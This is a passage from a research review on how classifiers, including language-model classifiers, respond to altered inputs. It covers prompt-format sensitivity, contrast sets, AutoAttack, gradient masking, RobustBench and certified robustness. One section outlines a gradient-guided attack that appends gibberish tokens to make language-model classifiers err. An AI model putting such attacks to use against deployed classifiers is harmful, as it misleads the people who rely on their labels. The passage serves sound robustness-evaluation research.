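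Otmakhova and colleagues' score is the percentage of examples on which a model goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right, so it can be much larger than the net loss of accuracy. When they replaced names with ones from less well-represented regions, most of the changes were from wrong to right. The samples are small. With 100 examples, a score of 10 has a margin of error of about six points either way, so a small difference between two models on one test could easily be due to chance.

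*Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026) also compares synonyms with paraphrases, using a classifier for AI-generated text. The classifier's accuracy fell gradually as random synonyms replaced more of the words, and more sharply as a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, paraphrased more of the sentences. But paraphrasing is a doubtful test for this task, because having a second AI model rewrite a text changes its origin and so may change its correct label.

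### Irrelevant text and model size

Text that has nothing to do with the task should not affect a classifier's answer. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested whether larger classifiers are better at ignoring such text. They trained ten sizes of Pythia, from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and several sizes of Qwen2.5 on classification tasks with 20,000 examples each.

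Their main attack adds ten tokens of gibberish to the end of the input. It uses the gradient to list promising replacements for these tokens, tries a batch of them, keeps the best, and repeats the process. It searches this way because a token can't be shifted slightly along the gradient, as a pixel value can. The success rate counts only inputs that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack.

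Size helped a great deal in one task and not at all in another:

| Task | Effect of size on the Pythia models |
|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? | The attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. |
| Is an email spam? | The attack succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. |
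| Which of two words is longer? | Larger models were no more robust. |

The word-length task is the most revealing because the correct label is beyond dispute. The prompt tells the classifier to ignore everything after the second word, so gibberish added there cannot change which of "initial" and "smooch" is longer. The largest model compared words more accurately than the smallest, with at least 96.0% accuracy on unaltered inputs compared with 87.6%, but it had not learned to ignore the text that followed them.

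Tokenisation may be part of the reason. A token's number does not show how many letters the token has, so a model has to learn each token's length from examples. Howe and colleagues did not test this. They gave the attack two rounds on this task and ten on reviews and spam, so success rates can be compared between models on the same task but not between tasks.

Among the Qwen2.5 models, size made some difference for reviews but not for spam. A cruder attack on the Pythia models drew ten random tokens and redrew them up to 1,280 times. Its success also varied unevenly with model size. All these attacks search for text that causes an error, so they do not show how often an ordinary email footer would change a label.

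### Prompt formats that mean the same

General-purpose language models can classify text without separate training for the task. The prompt contains an instruction, often a few solved examples, and the text to classify. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar, Choi and colleagues measured how much accuracy depended on the layout of such prompts.

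Sclar and colleagues generated the layouts with a small grammar. Each field has a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a place for the text. Spaces, line breaks or symbols join the fields. The grammar can change the separators, the spacing, the capitalisation of the descriptors and the numbering of answer options, for example from A and B to I and II, but it doesn't change the wording. They also kept the solved examples and their order the same. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) and earlier studies list both as further influences on the answer.

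The tests covered 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with ten random prompt formats for each. The median accuracy gap between the best and worst formats was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, for Llama-2-13B, was 76. In a task about types of stereotype, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%.

Comparing the best and worst of ten results slightly exaggerates a typical gap. If ten formats were all 60% accurate and each were tested on a separate set of 1,000 questions, the best and worst scores would differ by nearly five points on average by chance. The formats shared the same questions, so chance probably contributed less, and it cannot explain gaps of 50 points or more. Testing more formats also widened the gap. With 320 formats, the median gap was 17.1 points for Llama-2-70B, while GPT-3.5 had a median of 6.4 points and a maximum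 of 56.

No format was reliably good. When one format beat another on Llama-2-7B, it also did so on Llama-2-13B only 57% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Sclar and colleagues also made two small changes in succession and checked whether accuracy moved in the same direction both times. It did about a third of the time, as expected if the three accuracies were in random order. Accuracy does not vary smoothly from one format to the next, so a tester cannot find the worst format by following small gains or losses in accuracy.

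Sclar and colleagues could identify which of ten formats a prompt used from Llama-2-7B's last layer, with at least 98% accuracy on all 31 tasks they analysed. When the format was easier to identify from the two directions in which the layer's representations varied most, the accuracy gap between formats tended to be larger, with a moderate correlation of 0.42. This suggests that the formats with the largest effects on accuracy also change the network's internal representation the most, though it does not show that one causes the other.

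More recent models are still sensitive to prompt format. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) summarises a 2024 study that compared plain text, Markdown, JSON and YAML prompts on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The study found that no format was always best, and that GPT-4 was less sensitive to format than GPT-3.5 but still affected by it. Wording can matter too. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports that Mizrahi and colleagues tested 20 models on 39 tasks and found that paraphrasing the instruction changed which models performed best.

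### How much comes from the scoring?

Some of these differences may come from how researchers turn a model's output into a label. Sclar and colleagues mainly used ranking, which takes the valid answer with the highest probability. They also used exact matching, which requires the output to begin with the expected answer, so a model that writes "The answer is B" instead of "B" gets no credit. With exact matching, the median gaps rose to between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model. For Falcon-7B, accuracy correlated at 0.94 with the share of outputs that matched any valid answer.

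The scoring rule can affect which format appears more accurate. In Sclar and colleagues' exact-matching examples, accuracy on the stereotype task was 61.2% with the colons and 33.2% without them, whereas with ranking it was higher without them. This comparison assumes both sets of examples come from the same model.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that most measured prompt sensitivity is an artefact of rigid scoring. They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash from 2025, with 12 prompt templates that varied the wording of the instruction and the form of the answer. They scored the answers first by fixed rules, then by giving Gemini 2.0 Flash the correct answer and having it judge whether the model's reply meant the same.

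On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy under the fixed rule ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. Using GPT-4o-mini as the judge gave nearly the same result, so the stability does not depend on one judge. A judge is not always necessary, since on mathematics problems a program that recognised equivalent expressions ranked the models about as consistently.

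But individual answers can change from right to wrong even when accuracy is stable. The table shows results for three multiple-choice benchmarks. The middle columns give the average correlation between the rankings of four models under different templates, where 1 means the same order every time. For the last column, people checked Gemma 2's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates.

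| Benchmark | Ranking agreement, fixed rule | Ranking agreement, judge | Questions always right or always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |

On ARC-Challenge, the template therefore affected whether the answer was right for 7 of the 50 questions. Average accuracy barely moved, so gains and losses must have nearly cancelled out, as they can when a new image decoder corrects some labels and makes others wrong. On GPQA Diamond, a much harder set of science questions, the template affected correctness for 24 of the 50. This figure is hard to reconcile with Hua and colleagues' description of the effect as minimal. Some of the changes could be rating errors. Random sampling is an unlikely cause, because the models always chose the most probable next token.

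Hua and colleagues make a strong case that rigid scoring exaggerated swings in average accuracy for the models they tested. They do not show that the swings in the older study would disappear, since that study used different models and formats. Their fixed rule for multiple-choice questions was also a form of ranking. Ranking can misrepresent a chatbot that would normally reply in a full sentence, but some applications read the label directly from the probabilities. There, a change in the top-ranked label is a real change in the classifier's answer.

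*Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) analyses 140,000 outputs from four models on seven tasks, using five ways of asking for an answer. It finds that differences in accuracy depended strongly on whether a program could extract the answer, and that some models were much more sensitive to format than others. Software that depends on an answer still fails if it cannot read it, but the remedy may be a better parser rather than a better classifier.

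### Small edits that change the correct label

The edits described so far should not change a classifier's answer. A spam filter that labels every email "spam" would pass all of these tests, so testers also need edits that should change the answer. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked experts to make small edits that usually changed the correct label. A contrast set is a group of such edited inputs built around one original.

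In one example, an edit changes the claim that schools should require uniforms to a claim that schools should ban uniforms. A statement that uniforms emphasise social divisions then supports the claim instead of opposing it. The experts made the edits without looking for a particular model's errors, so contrast sets differ from adversarial examples in how they are made as well as in whether the label changes.

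Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a model with the best or nearly the best performance on each. The table shows four of the datasets. A set counts as fully correct only if the model is right on the original and on every edited version.

| Task | Model | Original inputs | Edited inputs | Sets fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? (IMDb) | BERT | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
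| Does a statement support a claim? | RoBERTa | 90.3% | 85.7% | 78.8% |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | RoBERTa | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
| Is a sentence true of two images? | LXMERT | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |

The edited texts were not much harder for people. Human accuracy fell from 94.3% to 93.9% on film reviews and from 91.5% to 90.3% on statements and claims.

BERT's failures on the film reviews seem to have been almost all cases in which it kept its answer when it should have changed it. There are only two labels, and each review has one edited version with the opposite label, so a model that keeps its answer gets exactly one of the two right. If BERT's accuracy on the chosen originals was typical, it got only the original right in about 16% of pairs and only the edited version right in about 6%. It got both right in 77.8%, which leaves almost no pairs in which it got both wrong.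 Not all of these edits were tiny, since experts sometimes rewrote several phrases.

Gardner and colleagues attribute these failures to gaps in the data. In one dataset for testing whether one sentence follows from another, the word "cat" almost never appears when the answer is yes. A classifier can treat "cat" as evidence against yes and still do well on ordinary test data, which has the same gap. An edit that changes the answer but keeps the word reveals this shortcut. A good score on contrast sets is weaker evidence than a bad one, because a few edits cannot cover all the nearby texts.

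Newer models still make errors on edits of this kind. Otmakhova and colleagues included several forms of negation, such as "not afraid", "fearless" and "not unafraid", and used the annotators' new labels to decide whether the answer should change. Negation was especially harmful across the models they tested, more so than surface errors such as swapped letters.

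## How robustness is measured

Every measure of robustness needs a set of altered inputs and a rule for turning the results into one number. The common measures differ in both, so they can rank the same classifiers differently.

### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Robust accuracy depends on how a classifier handles every change within a budget. For a CIFAR-10 picture in an ordinary image file, an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows up to 17 settings for each of the 3,072 values, or about 10³⁷⁸⁰ different pictures, which is too many to check one by one. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, and that exact methods are too slow for large networks.

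An attack tries only a tiny fraction of the allowed variations of each image and can miss ones that cause errors, so the share of images still classified correctly after the attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy. If the attack is weak, this bound can be far above the true value.

Averaging the results of several attacks can hide failures, so an image should count as a failure if any attack succeeds on it. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on half of the test images and another fools it on the other half. Accuracy is 50% under each attack, and the average is also 50%, but the robust accuracy is 0%. Croce and colleagues criticize an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, for this kind of averaging.

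The bound also applies only to the images tested. Attacks are slow, so researchers often use a sample. For example, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) reports attacks on 1,024 validation images. With a sample of that size, chance alone can move the result by up to about three percentage points either way.

### Defences that hide the gradient

Gradient masking is a common cause of robustness scores that are far too high. It occurs when errors exist within the perturbation budget but the classifier's gradient does not help an attack find them.

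Suppose a program rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before passing it to the network. Raising a value from 0.62 to 0.63 has no effect, so the gradient is zero and PGD never leaves its starting point. Raising a value from 0.64 to 0.66 changes what the network receives from 0.6 to 0.7, which could contribute to an error, but the gradient at 0.64 is still zero.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found this problem in a defence called thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros that fills up like a thermometer. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The defence's designers could not use ordinary PGD on these codes, so they built their own attack. On CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 0.031, the network was 50% accurate under this attack, or 80% if it had also trained on examples from the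 attack.

Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to compute the network's answer, but replaced its sudden jumps with smooth ramps to compute the gradient. This gradient is slightly wrong but still useful over many steps. Their attack reduced the 50% accuracy to 0% and the 80% accuracy to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding left accuracy at 47%, so adding the encoding had made the network easier to fool. They attribute this to training against a weak attack, which had not prepared the network for a stronger one.

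The study covered nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference. The designers of all nine had claimed robustness even against an attacker who knows the network's weights. Seven of the defences hid the gradient, and new attacks defeated six of them completely and one partly. The other two used adversarial training.

Randomness can also hide the gradient. One of the seven defences randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. Its designers reported that under their strongest attack, the network still correctly labelled 32.8% of the images it had originally labelled correctly. They considered it computationally impossible to attack a larger set of random choices. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random choices at each step of their attack, which reduced accuracy to 0%.

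Test results that break any of the following rules are a sign of masking. An attack that uses the gradient should do at least as well as one that does not, and many small steps should do at least as well as one large step. Random sampling should not find errors that a gradient search misses. With no limit on the change, accuracy should fall to 0%, because the attacker can replace the whole picture with one from another class. The thermometer network had already failed the first check. Changes made for a different network had reduced its accuracy to 67%, while the designers' attack, which had full access to the network, had left it at 80%.

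### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Athalye and colleagues recommend an adaptive attack, one designed for a particular defence by someone who knows how it works. But a poor adaptive attack can also miss errors, and results from different attacks are hard to compare. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, therefore proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for every new defence. It runs four attacks with fixed settings:

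- Auto-PGD with the usual loss takes 100 steps. It starts with a step size of twice the budget, and when progress stalls it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far.
- Auto-PGD with a different loss aims in turn at each of the nine wrong labels with the highest scores.
- FAB, which also aims at nine wrong labels, looks for the smallest change that causes an error, instead of the most harmful change within the budget.
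- Square Attack makes up to 5,000 random changes, keeps those that help, and never uses the gradient.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

The second loss is there because the usual one can mask the gradient by accident. Suppose the correct label has a score of 10 and the other two labels have scores of 8 and 2. The confidence in the correct label is 88%. Multiplying every score by 100 never changes the answer, but the confidence in the second label drops to about 10⁻⁸⁷. A 32-bit number cannot store anything that small, so the computer rounds the gradient to zero. Croce and Hein's alternative, for an image with the correct label, is

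−(highest score − second highest) / (highest score − third highest).

In the example it equals −2/8 = −0.25 before and after the multiplication. Across the L∞ models in their comparison, Auto-PGD left an average accuracy of 54.0% with the usual loss and 48.5% with this one. Ordinary PGD with momentum and its best fixed step size left 54.8% with the usual loss, so changing the loss lowered accuracy far more than the automatic step size did.

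The table shows the accuracy of five CIFAR-10 networks under each attack, with an L∞ budget of about 8/255. The teams led by Madry and Carmon used adversarial training, while those led by Pang, Chan and Xiao relied mainly on other methods.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Auto-PGD, usual loss | Auto-PGD, new loss | FAB | Square | All four | Original claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | 89.7% | 61.7% | 59.5% | 60.1% | 66.6% | 59.5% | 62.5% |
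| Madry and colleagues | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| Pang and colleagues | 93.5% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 31.4% |
| Chan and colleagues | 93.8% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% | 15.5% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |

The three gradient-based attacks give roughly the same result for the two adversarially trained networks. For the others, the result depends heavily on the attack. Auto-PGD with the usual loss almost never fooled Pang and colleagues' network, although an error existed near every image. FAB found no errors in Xiao and colleagues' network beyond those the network made on clean images.

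Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test 49 networks without random components. For 48 of them, it gave a lower accuracy than each network's original paper had reported, by more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for 8. For the other network, the original paper reported an accuracy 0.03 points lower than AutoAttack's, after an attack with 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

### RobustBench and its standings

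RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack as its standard test. It limits perturbations to 8/255 (L∞) or 0.5 (L2) for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 (L∞) for ImageNet. To keep the test reliable, Croce and colleagues excluded classifiers with zero gradients, random components or an optimisation loop that runs for each input. Athalye and colleagues had found these to be the main sources of masking.

AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Xiao and colleagues' network satisfied all the rules, but Square Attack did much better on it than the gradient-based attacks. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one, accuracy fell from 18.5% to 7.4%. AutoAttack now prints a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points below what the other attacks reach. The leaderboard also has a column for the lowest accuracy that any known attack has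 produced.

The most robust CIFAR-10 network differs between the two columns. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which catalogues 186 RobustBench models and their accuracy on clean images, gives first place to a network with 75.28% robust accuracy in the AutoAttack column and 93.6% clean accuracy. This network uses MeanSparse, an addition to a trained network that removes small deviations of its features from their averages. An attack adapted to MeanSparse reduces the robust accuracy to 73.10%, so RobustBench ranks the network second, behind the same network without MeanSparse, which has 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy.

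The same reversal occurred with another CIFAR-10 network and, on the RobustBench list for CIFAR-100, with a third:

| Network before the addition | Robust accuracy without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

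When tested with AutoAttack alone, all three networks appear more robust with MeanSparse, but the adapted attack shows no evidence of a gain for any of them. The adapted attack uses a smooth substitute for the step that blocks the gradient, as Athalye and colleagues did for thermometer encoding. Gradient masking is therefore a likely reason for the apparent gains.

The leading network dates from 2024, and Bunzel reported in July 2026 that RobustBench had no newer models. Robust accuracy had improved substantially by 2024. On the same list, Madry and colleagues' 2018 network has 44.04% robust accuracy, and a normally trained network has 0%. Scores on different lists are not directly comparable because the ImageNet budget is half the CIFAR-10 budget.

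### Proving that a label cannot change

A certificate is a proof that no change to an image within a certain distance alters the classifier's label. A method can fail to find a proof even when no change within that distance would alter the label, so the share of images that are both correctly labeled and certified is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

The lower bound from a proof and the upper bound from an attack are sometimes close. For one MNIST network that Croce and Hein tested with an L∞ budget of 0.3, the proven robust accuracy was at least 93.32% and the accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so the true figure lies between the two. RobustBench lists a small CIFAR-10 network with 32.24% proven robust accuracy and 32.64% accuracy under attack, but its clean accuracy is only 44.73%. For networks trained without certification, the provable figure is often far below the true robust accuracy,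 so a poor certified score does not show that a classifier is fragile.

Randomized smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues analysed in 2019, can certify large networks because it needs only their answers. It makes many copies of an input, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and answers with the label that the network gives most often. If the network gives the winning label on a share p of all possible noisy copies, and p is above one half, then the winning label cannot change within an L2 distance of

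σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Suppose an attacker moves the input a distance r in some direction. The noisy copies are then centred on the new position, so points farther along that direction become more likely and points farther back less likely. The size of this effect depends only on how far along the direction a point lies. The winning label therefore loses the most votes if the network gives it only to the points farthest back, which lie on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to that direction.

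Ford and colleagues' formula for converting an error rate into a distance is exact when the boundary is flat. The boundary is then σ × Φ⁻¹(p) from the original input. Moving the input a distance r straight toward the boundary leaves a distance of σ × Φ⁻¹(p) − r. As long as that is positive, more than half of the noisy copies still get the same label.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. Ford and colleagues had to assume a flat boundary, but this calculation does not need that assumption because a flat boundary is the worst case. The guarantee covers only the vote over noisy copies, so the network on its own may make an error at a much smaller distance.

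Nobody knows p exactly, so the method estimates it from a sample of noisy copies and uses a cautious lower limit. If 9,900 of 10,000 copies receive the winning label, the limit at 99.9% confidence is about 0.9865 and the radius is 1.11 instead of 1.16. The number of copies also caps the radius. With σ = 0.5, the radius is at most 1.23 for 1,000 copies and 1.91 for 100,000, even if every copy gets the same label.

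The 99.9% confidence applies to the sampling. For any one input, the chance that an unlucky sample leads to too large a radius is at most 0.1%, so 10,000 test images would produce at most ten such errors on average. If the estimate of p is sound, the proof covers every change within the radius, whatever method the attacker uses. The confidence does not cover whether the winning label is correct, and a later vote on a new sample has a separate small chance of giving a different answer.

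The norm also limits what the certificate covers. An L2 radius of 1.16 covers changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by about 5/255, but not by 8/255. For a photograph with 150,528 values, the same radius covers changing every value by only about 0.76/255, which is less than the smallest step in an ordinary image file.

### Average error under corruption

The simplest measure of robustness to corruption is average accuracy over all corruption types and severities, which RobustBench uses for its corruption lists. This average can hide complete failure on one type, since a classifier that is perfect on 14 of 15 corruptions and always wrong on the last still scores 93%.

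Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each error rate with that of a baseline model. Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, set out the formulas. Let E be a model's error rate on clean images, E(c) its error rate under corruption c, and B and B(c) the same rates for the baseline. Then:

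- Mean corruption error is the average of E(c) / B(c) over all corruptions.
- Relative corruption error is the average of (E(c) − E) / (B(c) − B), so it compares only the errors that the corruptions add.

Lower is better for both. An example with two corruptions shows how they can disagree:

| | Clean error | Error with noise | Error with blur | Mean corruption error | Relative corruption error |
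|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 40% | 80% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Model A | 20% | 60% | 40% | 71% | 100% |
| Model B | 30% | 60% | 45% | 75% | 75% |

For model A, the mean corruption error is the average of 60/80 and 40/60, and the relative corruption error is the average of 40/40 and 20/20. Model B has the better relative score even though it makes at least as many errors as model A in every column. Its accuracy drops less under corruption only because it is less accurate on clean inputs to begin with. Relative corruption error helps separate sensitivity to corruption from general accuracy, but it is a poor basis for choosing a model.

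A weakness of mean corruption error is that it depends heavily on the corruptions that the baseline happens to handle well. Five extra points of error raise a corruption's ratio by 50 points if the baseline's error rate is 10%, but by less than six points if it is 90%. The relative measure becomes unstable when a corruption barely affects the baseline. If a corruption adds 0.5 points of error to the baseline and 2 points to the model, its ratio is 400%.

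Koddenbrock and colleagues found a similar disagreement when comparing real models. They tested CLIP, SigLIP and ALIGN, which match images to text, in six fields, including medical scans, driving and satellite pictures. GPT-4o chose suitable corruptions for each field from a fixed list. CLIP had the best mean robustness overall, but SigLIP had better relative robustness in some of the specialised fields.

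They also used the flip rate, the chance that a corruption changes the model's answer from the one it gave for the clean image. They divided this by the baseline's flip rate and called the result the mean flip rate. If blur changes 25% of a model's answers and 50% of the baseline's, the mean flip rate is 0.5. Neither measure needs correct labels, so a hospital could use them on scans that no doctor has labelled yet. As with the image decoders, the flip rate can be much higher than the loss of accuracy, because some answers change from wrong to right and offset the new errors.

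### The chance of an error under stated noise

Probabilistic robustness is the chance that a classifier stays correct under random changes to the input drawn from a stated distribution, such as Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Testers estimate it by applying many random changes to each image and counting the errors.

A tester can average the error rates of all the images or count the images whose error rate is below a threshold, and the two methods can give very different impressions. Suppose one classifier is wrong on half of the noisy copies of each of 10 images and never wrong on the other 90. A second classifier is wrong on 5% of the noisy copies of every image. Both have an average error rate of 5%. But if the tester counts an image as robust only when its error rate is below 1%, the first classifier scores 90% and the second scores 0%.

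A good score on noisy inputs is a poor guide to how a classifier will handle unfamiliar kinds of noise, as Geirhos and colleagues found, or to how close the nearest error is, as Ford and colleagues found. Randomized smoothing also counts the classifier's answers on noisy copies of an input, but it can give a worst-case guarantee because it uses the most common answer as the prediction.

The measures also differ in how a classifier could improve its score without becoming more robust:

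| Measure | What the score describes | Are correct labels necessary? | How the score can improve without a real gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack | Upper bound on worst-case accuracy | Yes | The classifier hides its gradient |
| Certified accuracy | Lower bound on worst-case accuracy | Yes | The proof becomes tighter while the classifier stays the same |
| Mean corruption error | Errors under corruption, relative to a baseline | Yes | The tester picks a weaker baseline |
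| Relative corruption error | Errors added by corruption, relative to a baseline | Yes | The classifier makes more errors on clean images |
| Flip rate | How often the answer changes | No | The classifier gives every input the same label |
| Probabilistic robustness | Chance of a correct answer under stated noise | Yes | The tester picks weaker noise |

### Does a norm capture "almost the same"?

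Accuracy under attack and certified accuracy both depend on a norm and a budget, and a budget makes sense only if no change within it alters the correct label. An L∞ budget of 0.5 violates this condition when pixel values run from 0 to 1, because an attacker can turn every picture into the same plain grey image. A classifier can give that image only one label, so its robust accuracy on ten equally common classes cannot exceed 10%. The usual budget is far below 0.5 for CIFAR-10, but it is 0.3 for MNIST.

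Even a modest budget can allow a meaningful change to a small part of a picture. Croce and Hein used an L2 budget of 3 for some ImageNet models. Suppose a photograph shows a distant traffic light two pixels wide and two high. Turning it from pure red to pure green changes two colour values in each of the four pixels by 1, so the change has a length of √8, or about 2.8, which is within the budget. If the task is to name the colour of the light, a classifier that correctly switches its answer from "red" to "green" would count as having failed.

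Tramèr and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error. A classifier is too sensitive if its answer changes when the correct label does not, and too invariant if its answer stays the same when the correct label changes. Robust accuracy detects only the first kind, and training a classifier to score well on it can encourage the second.

Many harmless changes also lie outside the usual budgets. Brightening a whole picture by a tenth of the range has an L∞ size of 0.1, more than three times 8/255, yet a person would still recognise everything in it. Raising the budget to 0.1 would include this change, but it would also allow every other change up to that size, including some that might alter what the picture shows. Croce and colleagues cite research on other limits, such as how far pixels may move or how much colours may shift. Each covers another set of harmless changes but leaves out others.

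Croce and colleagues regard robustness to small changes under a norm as necessary but not sufficient. They found that CIFAR-10 networks with higher robust accuracy also tended to be more accurate on corrupted images, on a newly collected test set and on pictures from another source. But these networks often had higher clean accuracy too, so the correlation does not show that robustness to small changes caused the other gains.

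## What reduces the sensitivity, and what it costs

Most classifiers with high robust accuracy get it from adversarial training, which means training on inputs altered to make the current version of the classifier err. This takes several times as much computation as ordinary training and usually lowers clean accuracy. Training on noise or mixed images takes less computation than adversarial training, but it protects mainly against corruption.

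### A minimisation over a maximisation

Goodfellow and colleagues trained on single gradient-sign steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used PGD instead and wrote the goal as a formula:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label and δ for any perturbation within the budget. The maximisation is the attack and the minimisation is the training. If δ is always zero, the formula describes ordinary training.

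If the worst loss within the budget is below 0.69, the confidence in the correct label stays above one half, so no permitted change can alter the answer. However, PGD can miss the worst perturbation, so a low loss in training does not prove that an image is safe.

For CIFAR-10, one training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of images with their correct labels.
2. Move each image to a random point within the L∞ budget of 8/255.
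3. Keep the weights fixed and take seven PGD steps of 2/255 to raise the loss.
4. Compute the loss on the altered images, using the original labels.
5. Adjust the weights to lower that loss.

The next step attacks the updated network, so the search has to start again each time.

Step 5 treats the altered images as fixed, although different weights would have produced different images. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions when the search finds the true maximum. Networks with ReLU neurons are not smooth and PGD finds only approximate maxima, so the theorem does not strictly apply. Mądry and colleagues therefore tested the search's reliability by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended in many different places, but with very similar losses. Much worse perturbations could still exist, but gradient searches seem unlikely to find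 them.

The resulting CIFAR-10 network had 87.3% accuracy on clean images, compared with 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training. Its accuracy under PGD with 20 steps was 45.8%. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, accuracy was 98.8% on clean images and 89.3% under the strongest attack.

Network size mattered a great deal. Mądry and colleagues found that very small MNIST networks could learn the task with ordinary training but gave every digit the same label when trained on PGD examples. A robust boundary has to stay outside the whole box of permitted images around each training example, not just separate the examples, and a small network may be unable to represent such a shape.

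### The cost of one step

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, counted the computation needed for a common version of adversarial training with ten PGD steps. Their unit is one forward pass, in which the classifier turns an image into scores.

| Part of the training step | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
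|---|---|---|
| Searching for the perturbation | 0 | 21 |
| Computing the loss | 1 | 2 |
| Computing the gradient for the weights | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 3 | 27 |

Each PGD step takes about two passes, one to compute the scores and one to work back to the image. The search also needs one pass for the unaltered image. The other two parts of the training step take twice as much computation because this version uses a loss called TRADES, which compares the network's output for the clean image with its output for the altered copy. In total, a training step takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. By the same count, the seven-step method of Mądry and colleagues takes 17 passes, nearly six times as many as an ordinary training step.

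### Why protection against one norm may not extend to another

A classifier can be robust under one norm and fragile under another. An example is a pair of classifiers that each compute a weighted sum of 3,072 values. Classifier A gives one value a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0. Classifier B gives every value a weight of 0.01. Suppose both have a margin of 1 for some input, and any value can change by up to 1.

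| Smallest change that reaches the boundary | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 1 | 0.033 |
| L2 | 1 | 1.80 |
| L0 | 1 value | 100 values |

A is about thirty times as robust as B to L∞ changes, but B is more robust to L2 and L0 changes. Training against L∞ changes would therefore favour A, while training against L2 changes would favour B.

The changes allowed by the two budgets also overlap only partly. An L2 budget of 0.5 allows a single value to change by about 16 times the L∞ limit of 8/255. Under that L∞ limit, the total change to a CIFAR-10 picture can have an L2 norm more than three times the L2 budget.

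Training against changes limited in one norm can give some protection against changes limited in another. Mądry and colleagues attacked their L∞-trained MNIST network with L2 changes, and it remained quite accurate even at a length of 4.5, which is enough to confuse people on some digits. They used PGD, so the true robustness could be lower. Even under L∞, the network's accuracy fell sharply when the budget went slightly above the 0.3 used in training.

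### Noise and mixed images

Random noise needs no search, so training on it costs hardly more than ordinary training. Its effect on a weighted sum is easy to calculate if the loss is the squared difference between the sum and a target. Adding independent noise with standard deviation σ to each value raises the average loss by

σ² × (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²).

Noise with σ = 0.1 raises classifier B's loss by only 0.003 on average. An attacker with an L∞ budget of 8/255 can shift the sum by 0.96, which raises the loss by 0.93 if the sum was exactly on target. That increase is about 300 times as large, although the attack moves each value by less than a third of the noise's standard deviation. Training on noise therefore puts much less pressure on a classifier's weights to change than adversarial training does.

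Training with one kind of noise helps a network handle that kind in use, but Geirhos and colleagues found that this training can fail completely on another kind. Training with noise also makes a network rely more on the broad patterns that fog and changes in contrast disturb.

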